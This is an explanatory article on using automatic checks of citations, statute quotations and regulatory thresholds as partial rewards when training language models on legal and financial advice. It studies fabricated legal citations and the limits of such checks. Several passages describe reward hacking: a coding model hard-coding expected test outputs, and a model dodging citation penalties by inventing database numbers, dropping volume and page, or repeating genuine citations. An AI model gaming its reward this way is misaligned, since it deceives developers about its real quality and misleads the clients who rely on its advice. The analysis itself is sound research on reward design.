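# Checkable Parts of Legal and Financial Advice as Partial Rewards in Training Language Models

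## What can be checked in legal and financial advice

When a large language model answers a legal or financial question, a computer can check parts of the answer, such as whether a cited court case exists, whether a quotation matches the statute, and whether a tax calculation is correct. It has no comparable way to check whether the case applies to the client's situation or whether a recommended plan suits the client.

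Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, and verifiable statements are the easiest to reward. Rewarding these statements produces a *partial reward*, which is a training reward computed from only some of the qualities that matter in an answer. A *check* is an automatic procedure that compares a piece of an answer with a database, an official text or a calculation. The *checked part* of an answer is what the checks score, and the *unchecked part* is everything else.

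### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, so the same question can produce many different answers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a distribution over all the answers it might give. The model writes its own answers instead of copying correct ones. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

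A common algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a single prompt.
2. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward *r*.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage*, *A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*, where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation.
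4. The algorithm makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update may move the policy.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

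GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a poor answer can still be rewarded if the others score lower. In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a real citation gets the same advantage as the poor reasoning that accompanies it.

This leaves room for *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving the improvement the designers wanted. For example, a coding model can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

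### Why mathematics and code come first

Mathematics and programming suit automatic rewards because the checks are quick to run and test what the user wanted. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests, many thousands of times in a training run. These checks are imperfect, since a faulty argument sometimes ends in the right number and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. But someone who asks for a sorting routine wants it to sort correctly, and tests come close to checking that.

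The checkable items in legal and financial advice are mostly inputs, such as the case, the section of the statute or the tax bracket. The recommendation based on them has no reference answer to check it against, and competent advisers can disagree about it. Events such as a court judgment or a market return give some evidence of whether the recommendation was right, but they come late and depend on much besides the advice.

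### Two short answers, sentence by sentence

Consider a woman in Illinois who believes that her employer dismissed her because of her sex, and who asks whether she can still sue. At a meeting 330 days ago her manager talked about her job ending. The letter of dismissal reached her 240 days ago. A model might give her this answer under US federal law:

| Sentence in the answer | Can a check settle it? |
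|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids dismissal because of sex. | Yes, against the statute |
| Before suing you must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and in Illinois you have 300 days to do it. | Yes, against the statute and a list of states with their own agencies |
| The Supreme Court held in *Delaware State College v. Ricks*, 449 U.S. 250 (1980), that time runs from when the employer communicates its decision. | In part: a lookup confirms the case, but the holding takes reading |
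| Counting from the letter you have 60 days left; counting from the meeting you are 30 days late. | Yes, by subtraction |
| What your manager said at the meeting was too vague to count as notice of a decision, so time runs from the letter. | No |
| You can still sue, and you should file the charge now instead of negotiating first. | No |

The woman's claim depends on what the manager said. If he told her plainly that the company had decided to let her go, *Ricks* weakens her claim. The professor in *Ricks* learned that his college had refused him tenure, then taught for another year under a final contract, and the Court counted the time limit for filing from the refusal. A model that wrote the sentence about vagueness without asking what the manager said would get the same marks on every check in the table as one that had asked, or one that told her she was too late.

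In the financial example, a single woman of 61 with a taxable income of $80,000 in 2026 asks whether to convert $20,000 of her traditional individual retirement account (IRA) into a Roth IRA. If she leaves the money in the traditional IRA, she will pay income tax when she withdraws it. If she converts it, she pays the tax now and can withdraw the money tax-free later.

| Sentence in the answer | Can a check settle it? |
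|---|---|
| You may convert any amount, whatever your income. | Yes, against the tax rules |
| The $20,000 counts as income for 2026. | Yes, if records show that the account holds only untaxed money |
| For a single filer in 2026 the 22% bracket runs from $50,400 to $105,700. | Yes, against the official figures |
| The conversion costs you $4,400 in federal income tax. | Yes, by calculation |
| Your tax rate in retirement will be above 22%. | No, it is a forecast |
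| Converting suits your plans. | No |

The choice depends on the forecast of her later tax rate. Let *t*₀ be her tax rate now, *t*₁ her rate later, and *g* the factor by which the account grows before she spends the money, and suppose that she pays the tax out of the converted sum. She ends up with 20,000 × (1 − *t*₀) × *g* if she converts and 20,000 × *g* × (1 − *t*₁) if she leaves the money alone. The growth factor cancels out, so converting leaves her with more exactly when *t*₀ is lower than *t*₁. If the account doubles, converting leaves her $31,200, while waiting leaves her $35,200 if her later rate is 12% and $30,400 if it is 24%.

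A check can confirm *t*₀ to the dollar, but the decision depends equally on *t*₁, which depends on her future income and future tax law. The decision may also depend on something she never mentioned. For example, if she plans to leave the account to a charity, which would pay no income tax on it, she gains nothing by paying the $4,400. If an answer doesn't include a question about her plans for the account, checking it for false statements won't reveal the omission.

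People who build checking tools for lawyers divide the work in a similar way. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project, a US non-profit that runs a free database of court records, Hicks (2026) pairs four kinds of mistake with what catches each. A citation lookup catches a case that does not exist. A careful read catches a real case that does not support the point. A citator, which is an index of how later decisions have treated earlier ones, catches a case that a later court has overturned. A lawyer who knows the client and the case catches a weak argument. Hicks also describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases cited in such briefs are real, so the briefs could pass an *existence check*, which confirms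 only that a citation points to a real authority with the stated name.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward for real citations, accurate quotations and correct sums. The reward does not directly cover the advice on whether the manager's words amounted to notice, or whether the conversion suits the client. That advice might still improve, because real law gives the model better material to reason from. It might also stay the same, or get worse, if real but irrelevant authorities earn the reward just as easily as relevant ones. The central question about partial rewards is which of these outcomes occurs, and under what conditions.

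### Why fabricated citations became the leading example

A *fabricated citation* refers to an authority that does not exist. Fabricated citations are easier to study than most other faults in machine-written advice, because an authority either exists or does not, and judges have described these failures in public decisions.

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that Mata's lawyers had limited access to federal case law through their research subscription and used ChatGPT to find authorities for their reply. They cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, Mata's lawyers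 stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The court also dismissed the claim because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries aboard international flights. To avoid dismissal, the lawyers needed a correct argument about the time limit as well as real citations.

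Lawyers rely on Westlaw and Lexis, the two major research services, to confirm that decisions exist. Both at first loaded the full text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, which Castel had attached to the court's order, and added links to the fake cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within a few days.

It is less clear how closely fabrication correlates with bad legal argument. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win after citing invented material, because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which a federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that cited a nonexistent appellate decision and quoted legislative text that was never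 enacted. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The district court called the errors clerical and maintained that its core legal reasoning was unaffected. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above it, rejected that defence, wrote that the district court had "ignored and manipulated governing law", and sent the case to a different judge.

### What the count of court decisions covers

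Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main public record of such decisions. His database grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of that month, about 90% of them decided in 2025. The database itself listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and 1,522 when its newest decision was dated 29 May 2026. According to Hicks, the total had passed 2,000 by November, and more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers.

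Part of the rise could reflect more watchful judges. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much, because nobody has since identified a large number of cases from 2023 and 2024. That point is fair but not conclusive. A case enters the database only if a court wrote about the problem at the time, and a judge who was not yet looking for invented citations would have left no record of them.

The database lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on content invented by AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged, and calls this a judgment call. Besides invented cases, the entries cover false quotations, misrepresented authorities and invented exhibits. Many of the decisions ended in a warning with no penalty. For *Mata*, the database records ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

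The omissions are larger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, notes that many invented citations probably escape notice, that courts do not mention all the ones they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely reach the research services. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) adds that Charlotin has not published the details of how he collects the data. Totals also vary by source. UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026, about 60% of them from people representing themselves, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797.

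The database also gives an uneven picture of who makes these errors and which AI tools they use. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn took 114 US cases involving lawyers from the database in October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Larger firms may use AI tools less, or may have staff who catch the errors before filing, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT.

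The database shows that fabricated citations are common enough to burden courts in many countries, but its count cannot yield an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI over the same period. It also omits advice that never reached a court, such as when a model wrongly tells a dismissed worker that it is too late to bring a claim and she gives up. Researchers have to test a model directly to find out whether a change in training has improved its advice.

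## Checking that a cited case exists

American lawyers cite a case by its place in a *reporter*, a numbered series of volumes that collects court decisions. The decision on filing deadlines from the Illinois example is cited as *Delaware State College v. Ricks*, 449 U.S. 250 (1980). Here 449 is the volume, "U.S." stands for the *United States Reports*, and 250 is the page where the decision begins. An existence check looks up the reporter, volume and page, and compares the case found there with the case named in the answer.

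Free Law Project, a non-profit, publishes free tools that do most of this checking. Its program eyecite finds citations in text, and a lookup service lets other programs search for them in CourtListener, the project's database of court decisions.

### From a block of text to a verdict

A check built on these tools takes five steps:

1. Eyecite picks the citations out of the answer by matching the text against thousands of patterns.
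2. It splits each citation into volume, reporter and page. It also records the court, the year and any *pincite* (the page within the decision that supports the point), and makes a best guess at the names of the parties.
3. The lookup service searches CourtListener for a decision at that volume, reporter and page.
4. The developer's own code compares the name of the decision that comes back with the name in the answer.
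5. The code returns a verdict: found, found under another name, or not found.

Extraction is the most dependable step. Cushman, Dahl and Lissner (2021) built *eyecite*'s patterns from more than 55 million existing citations, and estimate that the program recognises 99.9977% of them. Since the patterns came from those same citations, the estimate shows little about how well *eyecite* recognises the odd forms that a language model might write. *Eyecite* recognises only American citations, so a check on another country's law needs a different parser.

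The lookup depends on what the database holds. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the manual for the service, puts the database at 18,119,492 citations. Free Law Project (2024) gave a figure of nearly ten million when it launched the service in April 2024. For each citation the service returns one of five codes:

| Code | Meaning | Example from the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
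| 300 | The citation matches more than one decision | 1 H. 150, which fits both an Ohio and a Hawaii reporter |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the system knows no such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The reporter exists, but CourtListener has no decision at that address | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | The request held more than 250 citations, and the service skipped this one | The 251st citation in a long text |

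A developer who checks only for code 200 will accept some fabrications, because a fabricated citation can give the volume and page of a real case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The service returns the name of the decision it finds, but the manual describes no field that compares this name with the one in the text, so the developer has to write that comparison.

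Comparing names takes some judgment. A brief that Liu and colleagues examined cites *FOP Lodge No. 89*, which CourtListener lists as *Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County*. Another brief, written before lawyers had language models, misspells *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe". Code that requires an exact match would reject both citations, even though the cases are real. Looser matching would accept them, but it would also accept some wrong cases, since many cases have similar names.

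The service does not look up some invented cases. In a Nevada case, a man representing himself cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. The citation has no volume, reporter or page, so the service has nothing to search for. It returns an empty list if it recognises no citations in a text, and a developer who counted only failed lookups would record no fabrication. The service also ignores statutes, law journals, and the short forms *id.* and *supra*, which lawyers use to refer back to an earlier citation.

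Short citations can also make the lookup miss a real case. One genuine brief cited *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* as "130 S. Ct. at 608-09", referring to pages 608 and 609, which are inside the decision. The service looked for a decision starting at page 608 and returned code 404, although it found the case when given page 599, where the decision starts. Eyecite can usually match a short citation to the earlier full one, and the developer should do this before the lookup.

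The service accepts 60 valid citations a minute and 64,000 characters per request, which is enough for a lawyer checking one brief but slow for training. A training round with 128 prompts, eight answers per prompt and five cited cases per answer would produce 5,120 citations, which would take about 85 minutes to check. A developer can avoid the wait by keeping a local copy of the database. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes bulk files, which lag behind the live database, and a replicated copy that updates instantly.

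### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types. Only a non-existent citation and a mismatched name are visible to an existence check:

| Type of error | What is wrong | Can an existence check see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No real case matches the citation | Yes, if the citation has a volume, reporter and page |
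| Mismatched name | The name belongs to one case and the address to another | Yes, if the code compares names |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the pincite does not support the point | No |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case | No |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the statement it follows | No |

The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that finding a wrong page, a misquotation or misrepresented content requires the text of the opinion. A program can then find most misquotations by searching the text for the quoted words, but it must allow for the brackets and omissions that lawyers use to fit a quotation into a sentence.

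Misrepresented content is harder to detect, because a person or a model has to read the opinion and understand it. In a Pennsylvania defamation case, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words. *Blackwell* is a real case with that citation, but it contains no such rule. An existence check still gives full marks to this kind of *misrepresented authority*, a real authority cited for something it does not say or support.

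### How often models invent cases

To measure fabrication directly, Liu and colleagues took real filings that contained AI errors and inferred prompts that could have produced them. They gave these 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without lawyers are most likely to use. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the address.

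The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The best of the GPT-4o models from mid-2024 hallucinated only 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). The newer models also include more citations in each document, so the number of false citations per document grew faster than the hallucination rate.

These rates understate the total error because they leave out misquotations and misrepresented content. They may overstate the errors they do count, because the prompts came from filings in which AI had already made mistakes. They also cover free models up to late 2025, and the trend may differ for paid models.

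*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark released late that year, covers Thai statutes instead of American cases. It tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions and reported hallucinated citations alongside the scores. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (models anyone can download) recalled any Thai law. With the tool, 27 models scored higher and six scored lower. The best model, searching the law in force, scored only 7.78 out of 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use.

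Results on statutes don't carry over directly to American cases. A code numbers its sections in sequence, so almost any number within the range belongs to a real section. But if a model guesses a case's volume and page, the citation usually won't match a real case.

Models also did badly when they had to recall American cases. Phala, a computing company, summarises LegalCiteBench, a 2026 benchmark in which 21 models had to recall case citations without searching. The best scores were 6.80 out of 100 for retrieving citations and 6.35 for completing them. These figures and the 6.57% from the ChatGPT study measure different abilities. A model drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite and may pick those it remembers well, whereas LegalCiteBench required particular authorities.

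Researchers also count errors in different units. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they search real documents before answering. These figures cannot be compared with an error rate per citation, because one query can produce many citations and the evaluation also counted false statements about real law.

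### Agents that read the opinion

A language model might find the misquotations and misrepresented content that a lookup cannot. Liu and colleagues tested this with *agents*, programs in which a model searches, reads and decides over many steps. Their benchmark contains 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers wrote with AI, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, which the researchers verified by hand against Westlaw.

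The researchers ran the agents on 390 of the excerpts and measured precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged passages that contain an error, and *recall* is the share of errors that the agent flags. GPT-5 ran in the researchers' own agent program, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, a commercial agent. The comparison is therefore between whole systems rather than the models alone.

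| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched names | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 found more errors of every type than Claude Code, but it also raised far more false alarms, and about six in ten of the passages it flagged were correct. A developer who penalized a model for every passage GPT-5 flagged would therefore punish correct passages more often than wrong ones. The share of false alarms could be even higher outside the benchmark, where fewer than one excerpt in two contains an error and there is more correct text to flag by mistake.

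Both systems did badly on wrong page numbers, in large part because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed reporters. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Claude Code's 3.6% is also only a rough figure, with a stated margin of 14 points.

The near-perfect scores on non-existent citations make both systems look better than they are, because these citations are easier to reject than the ones a model is likely to fabricate. The researchers created them by inventing reporters, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". No such series exists, so the lookup service can reject the citation with code 400. A model that fabricates a case is more likely to cite a real reporter. The lookup then returns code 404, which it also returns for a genuine case that CourtListener lacks.

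Reading is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of its runs. At that pace, the training round with 1,024 answers would need more than 15,000 steps of searching and reading.

### Genuine cases that the database lacks

A *coverage gap* is a genuine authority that is missing from the database used for checking. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the 27,949 distinct citations in their collection of real briefs and did not find 2,854 of them (10.2%). Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis citations, which identify a decision by a number the commercial service assigned to it. The lookup sometimes fails even though CourtListener has the decision, because it doesn't have the commercial number.

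The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that returned nothing on CourtListener, and the agents differed widely in how often they flagged these as hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%.

GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it often checked sources other than CourtListener. When CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number, and accepted the citation. It used other sources to confirm 40 of the 132 citations and left 33 undecided. Claude Code tended to search for the text of the decision, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the commercial database number is correct.

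A plain lookup has no such second thoughts, so it matters how many failed lookups are fabrications. Let *p* be the share of citations that a model fabricates, and *g* the share of genuine citations that the database lacks. All the fabrications fail the lookup, and so does a share *g* of the genuine citations. The share of failed lookups that are fabrications is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*).

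If *p* is GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% and the database lacks 10% of genuine citations, then out of 1,000 citations, about 66 are false and 934 are genuine, and the database lacks about 93 of the genuine ones. The lookup fails for about 159 citations, and only about 41% of those are fabrications. The true share is probably lower, because the 6.57% includes citations with mismatched case names, and the lookup still finds a case for those.

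The 10% is an assumption, though it is close to the 10.2% in the real briefs. A model might cite fewer unpublished decisions than an appeal lawyer does, which would make the gap smaller.

The result also depends heavily on how often the model fabricates. With the same 10% gap, the three rates from the ChatGPT study give:

| Citations that are false | Failed lookups per 1,000 citations | Share of failed lookups that are fabrications |
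|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5 models) | 325 | 77% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 159 | 41% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o model) | 111 | 11% |

As a model improves, a larger share of the penalties falls on genuine cases. Early in training, most failed lookups are fabrications, so most penalties are correct. Once the model fabricates only about 1% of its citations, nearly nine penalties in ten fall on genuine cases. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, at least 90% of failed lookups would be fabrications only if the database lacked no more than about 0.8% of genuine citations.

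Some countries come closer to that standard than the United States does. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers nearly all judgments since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has said that a simple search there is enough to verify a citation. But when Liu and colleagues wrote their post, CanLII did not allow automated agents to use it.

### What the reward would teach

Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO and rewards each answer with the share of its citations that the lookup finds. The model writes four answers to the Illinois woman's question, each with five genuine citations. Three cite only *Ricks* and other published decisions, and each scores 1. The fourth cites four published decisions and an unpublished ruling from a federal trial court in Illinois about a manager whose remarks were as vague as the ones in her case. CourtListener does not have the ruling under its Westlaw number,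 so this answer scores 0.8.

The average reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. The fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and the others get +0.58 each. These advantages have the same magnitudes as those in the mathematics example when one attempt in four succeeded. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one missing database entry affects the model's update as much as a completely wrong answer would in a group of right ones. The penalty also applies to every token of the fourth answer, including its reasoning from the closest precedent.

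Over many prompts, this would push the model towards famous cases. CourtListener is more likely to include them, and the model has probably seen them often enough to remember the volume and page. A Supreme Court decision such as *Ricks* is a safe choice in any dispute about filing deadlines, even when a local ruling fits the facts better.

This is a prediction about training, and the ChatGPT study did not train any models. Its results do show that a model can mostly cite famous cases and still invent others. Liu and colleagues counted how often other decisions cite each case that the models named. For GPT-3.5 models the median was over 500, so they mostly cited landmarks, yet the early ones still hallucinated about a quarter of their citations. For GPT-4o models, which had the lowest hallucination rates, the median fell as low as 105. So a model can cite less familiar cases and rarely invent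 one. But the reward does not encourage this, because a landmark and a closer precedent earn the same score when the lookup finds both, and the landmark is less risky to cite.

If a developer leaves failed lookups of Westlaw and Lexis numbers out of the score to avoid penalising citations of real unpublished rulings, the model can invent such citations without penalty. Lawyers have already filed false citations of this kind. In a 2025 Pennsylvania case, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. If CourtListener lacks the number, the lookup fails whether the citation is false or genuine. The model could also escape the penalty by omitting the volume and page, as in "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", unless the developer penalises incomplete citations.

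A better repair is to run the cheap lookup on every citation and have an agent search other sources only for those that fail, which in the example are 159 out of 1,000. If the agent wrongly flagged 10.9% of the genuine cases among them and caught 93.5% of the fabrications, as Claude Code did on the benchmark, about 86% of the remaining penalties would fall on fabrications, up from 41%. That estimate is optimistic because the benchmark's fabrications cited reporters that do not exist, and citations a model invents would be harder to catch.

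## Checking statutory text and regulatory thresholds

Checking that a cited section exists is of little use for statutes, because most plausible section numbers are real. A better check compares the words in the answer with the official text as of a given date, since a legislature can rewrite a section and keep its number.

### Matching a quotation to the official text

Suppose that a model answers the dismissed worker in Illinois by quoting the time limit in Title VII, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-5(e)(1). A program can check the quotation in four steps:

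1. It extracts the name of the statute, the section number and the quoted words. A list of aliases helps, because lawyers also call this provision section 706(e).
2. It fetches the version that was in force on the relevant date.
3. It normalises both texts, removing differences that carry no meaning, such as line breaks, double spaces and curly quotation marks.
4. It looks for the quoted words in the official text, either exactly or approximately.

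Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, look up a citation by its quoted text instead of its section number. Their program searches a reference database for the provision closest in meaning to the quotation. The citation passes if the quoted words occur as an unbroken string in that provision, the section number matches and the statute's name is on a list of accepted names. This method can identify the section a misnumbered quotation came from. But if two provisions have nearly identical wording, such as a repealed section and its replacement, the program may pick the wrong one, and it does not compare dates. When the researchers used the check as a reward, their model raised its score mostly by repeating genuine citations.

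Exact matching rejects some legitimate quotations because lawyers shorten and reformat what they quote. *GRACE* (2026), a study of Canadian law, therefore counts a quotation as *grounded* if a program can trace it to the statute, even when it joins separate passages. This avoids penalizing the model for acceptable edits, but it can also accept a quotation that omits an exception between the joined passages.

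Other researchers measure overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words or characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the sequence has length *L* and the texts have lengths *m* and *n*, the score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*). Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained a model to reproduce Chinese statutes and rewarded it only when its character-level ROUGE-L score was at least 0.95.

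An answer can omit words that change a provision's meaning and still get a high word-level score. If it leaves out nine words of a 100-word provision, which is enough to remove an exception, it scores 2 × 91 / 191 = 0.953. If it leaves out only a single "not", it scores 0.995. Approximate matching suits a test of memory, but a check on legal advice should also require exact agreement on numbers and on words such as "not" and "unless".

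### Exact quotations that mislead

Errors are possible even with a perfect match. Four of the examples below concern the Illinois worker, who received her dismissal letter 240 days ago. The German example adapts a question from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026).

| Fault | What the answer quotes correctly | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted exception | She must file a federal charge "within one hundred and eighty days after the alleged unlawful employment practice occurred" | The same sentence allows 300 days where a state agency handles such complaints, so she has 60 days left instead of being 60 days late |
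| Definition elsewhere | Title VII forbids an employer to dismiss someone because of sex | Another section defines "employer" as one with at least 15 employees, and hers may have ten |
| Repealed version | The Illinois Human Rights Act gives her 300 days to complain to the state agency | Illinois extended the limit to two years from 1 January 2025 |
| Version not yet in force | In December 2024, a German tenant may object to a notice of termination by email | The new wording took effect on 1 January 2025, and until then the tenant had to sign a letter |
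| Wrong jurisdiction | The Illinois act gives her two years | That limit governs her state complaint, while the federal charge is due within 300 days |

A check that fetches the right version of the text catches both timing errors. If the question identifies the claim as federal or state, a program can also catch the wrong jurisdiction. Comparing text doesn't catch the omitted exception or the missing definition, because the quoted words are genuine, in force and cited by the right section number. A developer could require the model to quote whole subsections, but a model can quote an exception in full and still fail to apply it.

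### Choosing the version

The law that applies is usually the law in force at the time of the events, which may be years before the question. Prior and colleagues describe an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, causing the company a loss of €1.2 million. German law at that time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that applied the current cap would wrongly tell the company that it could recover the full loss.

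A list of effective dates does not always determine which version of a law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that new law generally does not govern earlier events, but there are exceptions, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect the parties better. A program can select a version once it has a date, but deciding which event sets that date may take legal judgement. The program does not check that judgement, though the developer can remove the need for it by writing the date into the question.

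Old versions of statutes can be hard to obtain. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of them in machine-readable form, so Prior and colleagues used a private website. Language models are not reliable enough to reconstruct old versions from the amending laws. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models produced the exact amended text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

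Collections of statutes have coverage gaps too. In *GPBam*, a benchmark of German public-law exams (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), 38.7% of the distinct provisions cited in the model solutions were state law, which was missing from a collection of 106,354 federal provisions. A check against federal law alone would reject all of those genuine citations.

### A threshold as a record

A regulatory threshold is a number that triggers a legal consequence. To check one, a program needs a record with five fields. Here are three American examples:

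| Field | Gift tax annual exclusion | Currency transaction report | Beneficial ownership filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The first 19,000 | More than 10,000 | More than 5 |
| Unit | US dollars per recipient per year | US dollars in cash per customer per business day | Per cent of a class of registered voting shares |
| Who it applies to | People who make gifts that the recipient can use at once | Banks and other financial institutions (casinos have their own rule) | Any person or group that beneficially owns the shares |
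| Effective date | 1 January to 31 December 2026 | Amount unchanged since 1972 | 5% since 1970, with new filing deadlines from 2024 |
| Source | Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Revenue Procedure 2025-32 | 31 CFR 1010.311 and 1010.313 | Securities Exchange Act, section 13(d), and 17 CFR 240.13d-1 |

The reference value for a threshold has to include the comparison, such as "more than" or "at least". A cash deposit of exactly $10,000 triggers no report, because the rule covers only larger amounts. The value also has to specify which deposits are added together. A bank must combine the cash deposits that it knows one customer made on the same business day, so two deposits of $6,000 trigger a report.

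A rule can also change while its threshold stays the same. The 5% figure was the same in 2023 and 2026, but since 5 February 2024 an investor who files the full form, Schedule 13D, has had five business days to do so instead of ten calendar days. An answer that gives 5% and ten days passes if only the percentage is checked, so the deadline needs its own record.

The annual gift tax exclusion shows why the source used for checking matters. The main sentence in section 2503(b) of the Internal Revenue Code still gives the figure as $10,000, but a later paragraph adjusts it for inflation, and the IRS publishes the result each year. A model that quotes only the main sentence passes an exact-match check against the statute with a figure that has been too low since 2002.

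Suppose a father gives his daughter $25,000 in cash in 2026, his only gift to her that year. He gets this answer from a model: "The annual exclusion is $19,000 per recipient. You have exceeded it by $6,000, so you must pay gift tax on $6,000." The threshold and the subtraction are right, but the consequence is wrong. He has to report the gift on Form 709, and the $6,000 reduces his lifetime exemption, which is $15 million in 2026. He owes gift tax only if he has already used up that exemption. If he believes the answer, he may cancel part of the gift for no reason.

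A similar mistake could be more serious with the cash report. A model might give the correct $10,000 figure and then advise a customer to split a deposit to avoid the report. A customer who follows that advice commits the federal crime of structuring, even if the money came from a legal source.

### Stale answer keys and dated keys

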